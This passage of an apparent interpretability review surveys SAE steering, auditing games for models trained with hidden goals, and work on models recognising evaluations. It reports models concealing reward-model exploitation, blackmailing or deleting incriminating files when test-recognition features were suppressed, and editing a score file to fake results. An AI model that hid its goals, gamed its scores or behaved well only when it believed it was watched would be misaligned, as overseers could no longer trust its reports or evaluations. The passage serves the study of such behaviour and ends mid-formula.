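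Choosing features this way didn't help with steering, though. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that detects a concept well can still be bad for steering. For example, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two numbers, and the same random noise is added to both. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering by adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't change.

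### Choosing features that steer

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov based their reply to AxBench on a similar distinction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words that the feature's direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well those words match the text on which the feature is active. The output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

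Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made a stronger case for SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to match SAE features to users' tags, such as "baseball". They discarded features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Removing the output score from the procedure changed the results only modestly, so most of the improvement came from better labels.

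This shows that AxBench underestimated what some SAE features can do, but the comparison with LoRA is generous to the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't train LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Prompting still beat the SAEs. Keeping the 50 best matches also tests something different from AxBench. It shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a good feature for that concept.

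Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They value it more as a check on labels. If activating a feature makes the model write about baseball, that is better evidence for the label "baseball" than texts in which the feature fired.

Other work tries to predict which features will steer a model before testing them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses only the SAE's weights. It finds that how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features partly predicts how strongly one must activate it to get a given effect, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.546. On Qwen3-8B, this closeness predicted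 whether a feature would steer at all, but not how strongly one must activate the features that did.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, look at what a feature connects to. In one example, two cross-layer transcoder features both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related words. When the researchers asked an Anthropic model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features for colour codes, and when they asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

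They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features to identify it. A normalised rank of 0 means Claude always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.446, and also adding the later features it connects to lowered it to 0.355.

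The test used only ten groups, which the researchers chose because their features looked alike, so these scores don't show how often ordinary feature descriptions mislead people. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a researcher who has read a feature's top examples may still not know what the model uses the feature for.

### Whether better reconstruction predicts better results

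SAE designers usually try to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. If better reconstruction predicts usefulness, newer designs should also do better on tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the probing performance of eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual SAEs.

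The SAEs in this comparison came from SAEBench, a set of evaluations by Adam Karvonen and colleagues. SAEBench measures reconstruction and other properties, such as how well a few features detect a concept, how much features absorb one another, and whether suppressing features can make a model forget a subject. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better but don't consistently score better on most of SAEBench's practical tasks.

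Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example of a useful method that a designer would reject by looking only at reconstruction. Their training requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation by itself, then a larger part, and so on. This makes a general feature less likely to stop firing on cases that a more specific feature also covers. Karvonen and colleagues found that these SAEs did slightly worse on the usual reconstruction measures but much better at keeping concepts separate.

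Readability scores can also mislead designers. Smith and colleagues point out that an average over all features gives a feature that almost never fires as much weight as one that fires constantly. For example, a dictionary might have 9,900 features for rare pairs of words, each scoring 0.9 for interpretability, and 100 unreadable features that fire often and score 0.1 each. The average over all features would be 0.89. But if one rare feature and 49 unreadable ones are active on a typical token, the average over active features would be only 0.12. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

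Even the weighted score didn't always match usefulness. When Smith and colleagues restarted some features before training their SAEs on chat data, the features became less interpretable on average but detected harmful intent better than the original ones. However, Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found some correlation between how interpretable features are and how well they steer.

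### Explanations tested on people

These tasks are all scored automatically, and none measures whether a person understands the network better. An older study of image classifiers, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), did measure that. Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test six methods that produce heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier's decision.

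Each participant saw 15 training images in three batches of five, with the classifier's answers. Some also saw heatmaps. After each batch, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images, shown without heatmaps. The researchers divided the accuracy of participants who had trained with heatmaps by the accuracy of those who had not, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

The heatmaps helped most with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. After the last batch, people who had seen heatmaps from the Grad-CAM method correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Three other methods helped significantly with a classifier of leaves. None of the methods helped people predict when a classifier would confuse two kinds of fox. A control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier generally did no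 better than people who saw none.

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its fidelity score, which measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels marked as important in the heatmap are removed. The more faithful methods weren't more useful. If anything, they were slightly less useful, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. The researchers suggest that a heatmap can correctly show which part of an image the classifier used without showing what it detected there. For example, a heatmap that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show which ear shape the classifier was detecting.

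Their summary covers fidelity metrics in general, but the main comparison uses only this one, with six methods in each of three settings. The participants also weren't experts and spent only five to eight minutes on the task. Still, the study is good evidence that designers can't assume a more faithful heatmap will teach people more. In 2023, Fel and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CRAFT, a method that also shows people which visual concepts a classifier uses. They reported significant improvements in two of the three settings.

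### When the baseline needs labels

In the tests on harmful intent and the 113 data sets, the researchers trained the SAE probes on the same labels as the baselines. Defenders of SAEs sometimes reply to the negative results that a probe needs labelled examples and an SAE doesn't, but that difference doesn't explain these results. The SAEs didn't help even in the experiments with very few examples, where a shortage of labels should have hurt the baselines most.

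Access to labelled examples explains much of the gap in AxBench's detection results, since the SAE feature with the matching label used none of the training examples. But labelled examples are cheap for a concept that someone can describe. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, so the 144 examples for one concept cost under a cent, and examples for all 16,000 concepts in their larger collection would cost less than $140. Prompting can work from the concept's name alone, and it beat the SAEs at both detection and steering.

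The reply is stronger when nobody can produce the right labels. For example, a model might give either the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts people will consider correct. The two answers might agree on every question people can check, so no labelled example would show which one the model was giving.

Marks and colleagues built a simpler version of this problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels didn't distinguish profession from gender. They then examined the SAE features the classifier relied on and removed those related to gender. This made the classifier depend much more on profession, without any examples that separated the two.

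A probe trained on those labels couldn't have done this, so losing to a probe on ordinary data is weak evidence of how a method would do in such cases. But a fair test still needs a baseline that works under the same restriction. In this example, a simple method based on deleting words also performs well, so the problem was easier than it looked.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, propose a way to reconcile the negative results with the continued enthusiasm for SAEs. They argue that SAEs lost on tasks where someone wants to detect a concept named in advance, steer towards it or make the model forget it, but succeeded on tasks where the researcher is looking for concepts not yet known.

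They also suggest that probes do better than SAEs because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and that prompting does better because chat models are already very good at following a prompt that names a concept. But neither a probe nor such a prompt produces a list of concepts that nobody had thought of.

One of their two main examples is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding out what makes news headlines attract readers. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and looks for features that predict how many people engage with them. The method is useful, but its discoveries about headlines can be true even if the SAE doesn't describe the language model faithfully. For example, a researcher can use new headlines to check whether ones about protests attract more readers, regardless of what the model was doing internally.

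The other example, the case studies by Lindsey and colleagues, did aim to explain a model, but lacked the strong baselines used in AxBench and the probing studies. The contrast between discovery and action may therefore come partly from how strictly researchers tested each.

Where researchers did add a baseline to a discovery task, the SAEs' advantage shrank. An SAE feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they doubted that they would have found this with linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries in two other data sets. One feature led them to sentences wrongly labelled as correct in a well-known grammar data set. Another showed them that AI-written texts in a different data set tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. They then found that logistic regression could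 reveal both problems. For the second, they ran their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation.

The SAE still made this work considerably easier, because public websites already list features with descriptions and examples. Kantamneni and Engels also expect their baseline to fail when the accidental pattern is only the second or third most important one, since a single probe combines everything it uses into one direction.

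Goel and colleagues' findings show that discovery and action overlap. They examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally refuses to blackmail anyone in a test where it is about to be shut down. Activating one feature made the model blackmail someone, while activating the others had no effect, even though two of the features had very similar top examples. An auditor who had discovered only that desperation features were active would have to act on them to learn which ones mattered, so work on choosing features that steer the model is useful for discovery too.

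Kantamneni and Engels suggest a test that would be fairer to SAEs, in which people have to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time. Comparing people who have SAEs with people who don't would measure the speed that Lindsey and colleagues claim for their tools.

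## Investigations of large language models

Researchers have compared investigators with and without interpretability tools, although most were AI agents, not people. To score such a comparison, researchers need models in which they planted the hidden behaviour themselves, so that they know the right answer. When nobody knows the right answer, they have to support their conclusions in other ways, mostly with interventions.

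### A planted goal

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an auditing game. Four teams investigated a model without knowing what goal the researchers had trained into it. The goal was to exploit systematic errors, or biases, in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Exploiting these biases can earn a language model a high score without answering well.

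Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that learned from invented documents about a made-up Oxford study of the biases of reward models. Researchers then trained it to exploit some of these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and penalised it for mentioning them, so it kept its motives secret when people asked. It also began to exploit biases it had only read about. For example, it would follow a poem with a rhyming verse about having written it. This suggests it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models as well as a few separate habits.

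*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal the model was concealing. This shows that people can sometimes uncover such a goal, but not how much any one tool helped. To measure that, a team would have to search both with and without the tool, and people can't repeat a search once they know the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues, who did know the answer, used the same model to study how such a goal works. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on it and found a feature for reward model biases. In ordinary text, the feature fired almost only on passages about the made-up study. But it fired on all 100 short requests formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and on only one of them without that format. The model had tied the concept to its role as an assistant, which the researchers hadn't expected.

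Suppressing this feature and several related ones lowered the probability that the model would start the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. Another bias that the model had only read about was towards telling users to call the emergency services. At the end of an answer about law schools, the model did this in 42% of samples and urged the user to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

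The chocolate habit had a different explanation. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, support for this answer came mostly from features for things like herbs, and only weakly from the bias features. Yet suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Suppose the habit adds 4 to the score for chocolate, the bias features add 1, and vegetables score 4.5. Removing the bias features lowers chocolate's score from 5 to 4, which changes the answer even though they supplied only a fifth of its support. An auditor relying only on the intervention could easily have mistaken the hidden goal for the main cause.

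This case shows that a graph can add detail to an explanation when researchers already know what they are looking for. It is much weaker evidence that a graph would have led them to the goal.

### Whether auditing tools help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable test using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

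The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
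|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many automatically written inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with many automatically written inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many automatically written inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue a document outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, which can reveal what kinds of users appeared in its training data. None of the three successful tools reads activations. They worked because a second language model wrote varied inputs and returned all the results. The same techniques gave no advantage when the agent had to write its own inputs.

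The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target model and listed the most active features at each token. A language model then discarded lists with no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this tool provided little benefit on any type of target. Across all five tools that read or changed activations, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and received the weaker training against confessions. On models with the stronger training against confessions, it fell by about 3.5 percentage points.

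The SAE tool helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one run out of 16 by chatting and in eight with the SAE, whose features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. However, it found the behaviour in 15 runs with automatically written prefills and in 15 with text completions. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate the SAE's usefulness.

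A tool could produce relevant evidence and still not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that agents neglected good tools, never using text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Another was that misleading output distracted them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

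The third cause matters most for the dispute over usefulness. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent then asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A researcher who scored the SAE by whether its features were relevant would have counted this case as a success.

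These results depend on the agent as well as the tools, and the gap may narrow as agents improve. The targets are also unusual. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that are easy to read, so tools that read activations might do worse on behaviours that develop more gradually. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which access to only a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

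### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly concern behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. In one, they investigated whether the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out the state or by recalling a memorised sentence. The graph suggested that it does both, with one path running from Dallas through Texas to Austin and other connections running directly from Dallas to Austin.

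When the researchers exchanged the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They also suppressed other groups of features one at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features stayed largely intact, and the model gave answers that weren't capitals. This pattern would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence, because the state and the request for a capital would then have no separate representations to suppress.

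The interventions don't show how much each path normally contributes. Exchanging states shows that the path through Texas can determine the answer, but the bias features in the chocolate example could also determine the model's output. The graph doesn't show the normal contributions reliably either, because training encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip intermediate steps, which may exaggerate the direct path. Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that models don't always use two steps for such questions, so this example doesn't represent all of them.

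### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymed and made sense.

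Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words that led up to the rhyme. The graph for the word "like" already included the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. The researchers also suppressed the features for both rhyming words and activated a feature for "green" at different tokens. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, which is good evidence that the model had stored its plan there.

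The intervention also worked on other poems. In a random sample of 25, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. This shows that the model can use such a plan, but not how often it makes one without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned a word, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan.

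### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

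In the simplest task, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only if the model's next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". The circuits contained features for the planned word. When a model had wrongly produced "a", making these features five times as strong often corrected the error, but amplifying random active features didn't help. The planned-word features had much less effect when the researchers held all other features fixed, so they work largely through later features rather than by promoting "an" directly.

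Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning when models wrote rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and activated features for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the steered model supply it again. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after this line and after the original line, whereas a line written to prepare for the new rhyme should have made that rhyme more likely.

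In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with a simpler method. They found a steering direction by averaging activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracting the average for another. They added it at a single token in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. Steering changed the rhyme and often the words before it. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, it changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

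Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by giving models only the second line of a rhyming couplet, without its last word. Even without the first line to rhyme with, every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues looked for any preparation for a rhyme above chance. Hanna and Ameisen looked for a difference between two lines while steering was already pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small effect. Their automatic rule for finding rhyme features also missed some features that an average over whole activations would include. Small models may therefore prepare for a rhyme a little without writing the whole line around it.

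Maar and colleagues object that the evidence from Haiku consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't examine. But their own study depended on those examples. Lindsey and colleagues used a resource-intensive tool to find an unexpected hypothesis, which Maar and colleagues could then test on 23 models without training any transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues had predicted roughly this division of labour.

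### Suppressing the recognition of tests

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had more immediate practical importance. The model often recognised that it was being tested. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into wrongdoing, it said so more than 80% of the time, and it did nothing wrong in any of them. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this awareness.

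Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on the model, describes training a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and comparing the final model with an earlier version from the same training. Several of the features that had strengthened most between the two versions on tests of misbehaviour responded to fake, fictional or machine-generated text. The researchers suppressed ten features, consisting of these and related ones, and four directions that they had found by subtracting activations for contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

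Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to take harmful actions in up to 8–9% of scenarios. In one scenario, it deleted files that would have incriminated it, which it normally refused to do. Suppressing ten random SAE features with the same strength produced no harmful actions.

The 8–9% figure is the highest of fourteen results, and most of the others were between 0% and 5%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because if every direction had a true rate of 1%, the highest of fourteen results from 100 scenarios each would typically be about 3%. But the researchers also adjusted the strength to make the effects of steering as visible as possible while keeping the model coherent, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

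The effect also varied between tests. In scenarios about sabotaging research, harmful actions rose from zero to one or a few in 50, but in scenarios about financial crime they stayed at zero. Even in the 100 original scenarios, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model has also genuinely improved.

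The researchers could have used prompts to make the scenarios seem more real, and they didn't need an SAE to derive the four directions from contrasting prompts. The SAE was useful because its results suggested that training had strengthened the representation of fakery, and the researchers didn't need a hypothesis beforehand about which concepts to compare.

### A revealed tendency or a side effect

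The harmful actions may reveal a tendency to misbehave that the model restrains when it recognises a test. Or steering may have damaged the model's judgement, in which case the tendency didn't exist before the experiment. In the example with the deleted files, the model acted without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic considers it possible that steering had made it reason less well.

The random features make general damage a less likely explanation, but they are an imperfect control because a random feature may have little to do with these scenarios. A stricter control would suppress features that are equally active in the scenarios but unrelated to testing, such as features for business emails. Researchers also can't assume that random directions are always harmless. In *Angular Steering* (2025), steering with random directions had little or no effect on five of six models but did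 affect the sixth.

More specifically, the suppressed directions may mix recognition of tests with ethical concern, even though the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The Google DeepMind team also raised this possibility. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that deception and power-seeking are among the behaviours that steering amplifies most easily. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines whether steering a trait with no explicit connection to refusal can interfere with safety training.

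Repeating the steering where the model doesn't suspect a test could help separate these explanations. Suppressing the direction in such cases should change little if it affects only the recognition of tests, but should increase misbehaviour if it also affects ethical concern. The scenarios about financial crime come close to this comparison, since the model mentioned a test in only 10% of them. Steering didn't cause any misbehaviour there, which is modest evidence against a general loss of ethical concern. However, the model may have suspected a test without mentioning it, or the scenarios may have been less likely to elicit misbehaviour.

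Evidence without steering would be more convincing. Anthropic took 1,000 answers from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Among these, stronger activation of the four features it had first identified weakly predicted better behaviour. Recognition of tests therefore seems to have some effect in the unaltered model, but these features explain only a small part of why its behaviour varies between good and bad.

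Researchers can also test the steering method on a model trained to have a known behaviour. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, notes about the kind of data a program uses, only when it believed it was under evaluation. Steering the model towards believing it was deployed reduced the type hints, which was the correct result. However, this success doesn't rule out side effects in the Sonnet experiment, where steering made harmful behaviour appear rather than suppressing a harmless habit.

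In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using linear probes and two newer methods that translate activations into words, but none of these methods predicted it reliably.

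The sign is an imperfect label for whether the model recognises a test. It appeared on 99.7% of exam questions from one benchmark but on only 5% of prompts from a test of harmful requests. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was being evaluated, that 5% rose to 94.3%. But in agentic scenarios about misbehaviour, which are similar to those in the Sonnet audit, the sign appeared only 0.4% of the time even when the model was told. Its absence there is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

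In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour.

### Which cases researchers publish

Lindsey and colleagues call their published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample", since they come from the quarter of prompts on which the method worked. Readers who see only successes will overestimate how reliable the method is. They can also misjudge the model, because some mechanisms are easier to see in a graph than others.

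Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions in two steps and half from memory. The method produces a clear graph for 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. It therefore produces clear graphs for 25% of all questions, and 80% of those graphs show two steps. Even if every graph is correct, a reader would conclude that the model uses two steps far more often than it does.

Interventions on the published examples test whether each account is true, but they don't measure how common the mechanism is. To measure that, researchers need to choose prompts before they know which ones will work, and report the failures. Lindsey and colleagues did this in part when they activated planned words in 25 random poems. Hanna and Ameisen drew up 985 first lines for their couplets, but traced circuits only where the model had completed the rhyme. They acknowledge that testing only successful rhymes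 inflated their measure of how accurately a model reproduced the original rhyme after its original line.

AuditBench avoids part of the problem by counting every run on all 56 models. But its 14 behaviours are all ones that somebody thought to plant and could describe, so an auditor can't assume that a tool's success rate on them will hold for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

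## Methods that describe internal states in words

An auditor looking for behaviour nobody has thought of needs a tool that suggests what to look for. SAE features and attribution graphs can do this, but someone has to interpret them first. Several newer methods instead produce a ranked list of words or a few sentences about an activation. This output is much easier to use, and Anthropic already uses such methods when it audits models before release. But readers can't tell from the wording whether a description is true, because a false one can be just as fluent.

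### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final layer's residual stream at that position and at every later one. The result is a Jacobian, the same kind of table that Olah used to compare transcoders with layers.
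2. Average these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
3. Take an activation h_ℓ from any new prompt and multiply it by J_ℓ.
4. Apply the model's own final step, which normalises the result and uses a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The tokens with the highest scores are the description.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

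scores = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the final step directly to the activation. This works fairly well in late layers but less reliably in earlier ones, which store information in a different form.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from what the model does with it in one prompt. Suppose a direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every context, and raises the score for "8" by 3 only in the 10% of contexts that ask about legs. The averages are 2 and 0.3, so the lens shows "spider". But if a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens does not show the word.

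The lens also measures only first-order effects, the effects of very small changes. If a later neuron responds only when its input passes a threshold, a small change may have no effect even though a large one would. Because the lens has one direction per token, a concept such as "prompt injection" (text meant to smuggle instructions to a model) appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a different readout that can score whole phrases. One of its checks is whether the ranking of a fixed set of phrases changes when researchers swap in another activation.

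The Anthropic researchers report that their qualitative results held up when they varied the lens by counting only effects on the current token, holding attention patterns fixed while calculating the derivatives, or averaging over different numbers of prompts. But when they replaced the derivatives with a map trained to predict the model's output, as in a method called the tuned lens, the map tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer.

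In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are noisy and mostly unreadable. In the last few layers, they mainly show the next token. The researchers don't know whether the early layers lack such content or whether the lens can't read it. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that something does change at that depth. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

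### Swapping one word for another

The main evidence for the lens comes from interventions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, so that an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", for example, would end up with 0.2 and 3. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

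Some success in such experiments is to be expected, because the researchers define each direction by its effect on the model's output. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby", for example, should change the sport in the model's answer. The spider example is a better test because the answer is a different word from the ones swapped. The "spider" direction could still contain a little of the direction for "8", so the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. Swaps of intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect earlier in the network than swaps of answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

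The lens is a very poor description when judged by reconstruction fidelity. About 25 words are active at a typical point in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance. To test how much this small part matters, the researchers represented the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each representation into a part that a few lens words could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the variance, changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the relevant lens words were kept at their normal values. A description that accounts for very little of an activation can therefore still capture most of what matters for a particular kind of behaviour.

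A word's appearance in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task, though. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in these tasks, so the researchers could find the difference only by intervening.

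The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the length of a line. So the researchers don't claim that monitoring the lens is enough to catch a misbehaving model. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass the representations that the lens reads, as the line breaks did.

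Even a relevant word needs interpreting. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" over the sentence in which it decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the fake data look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but the word alone can't rule out other readings, such as a representation of the scores' normal range. In another test, suppressing words such as "fake" and "fictional" made Sonnet 4.5 threaten blackmail some of the time. This result raises the same doubts about side effects as the earlier steering experiment on that model.

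A more demanding test was whether training the model to say something different when interrupted would change how it behaves when uninterrupted, as it should if the model reasons with representations of things it might say. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone stopped it mid-task and asked, then tested it without asking. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Suppressing 176 lens directions for words to do with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the original model's at 0.25. In a second test, about deceptive roles, suppression reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive.

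These figures come from Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders can't examine. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can repeat the swaps on those models. Anthropic also published invited commentary from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability.

### Turning an activation into sentences and back

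Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of features with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser with

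reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

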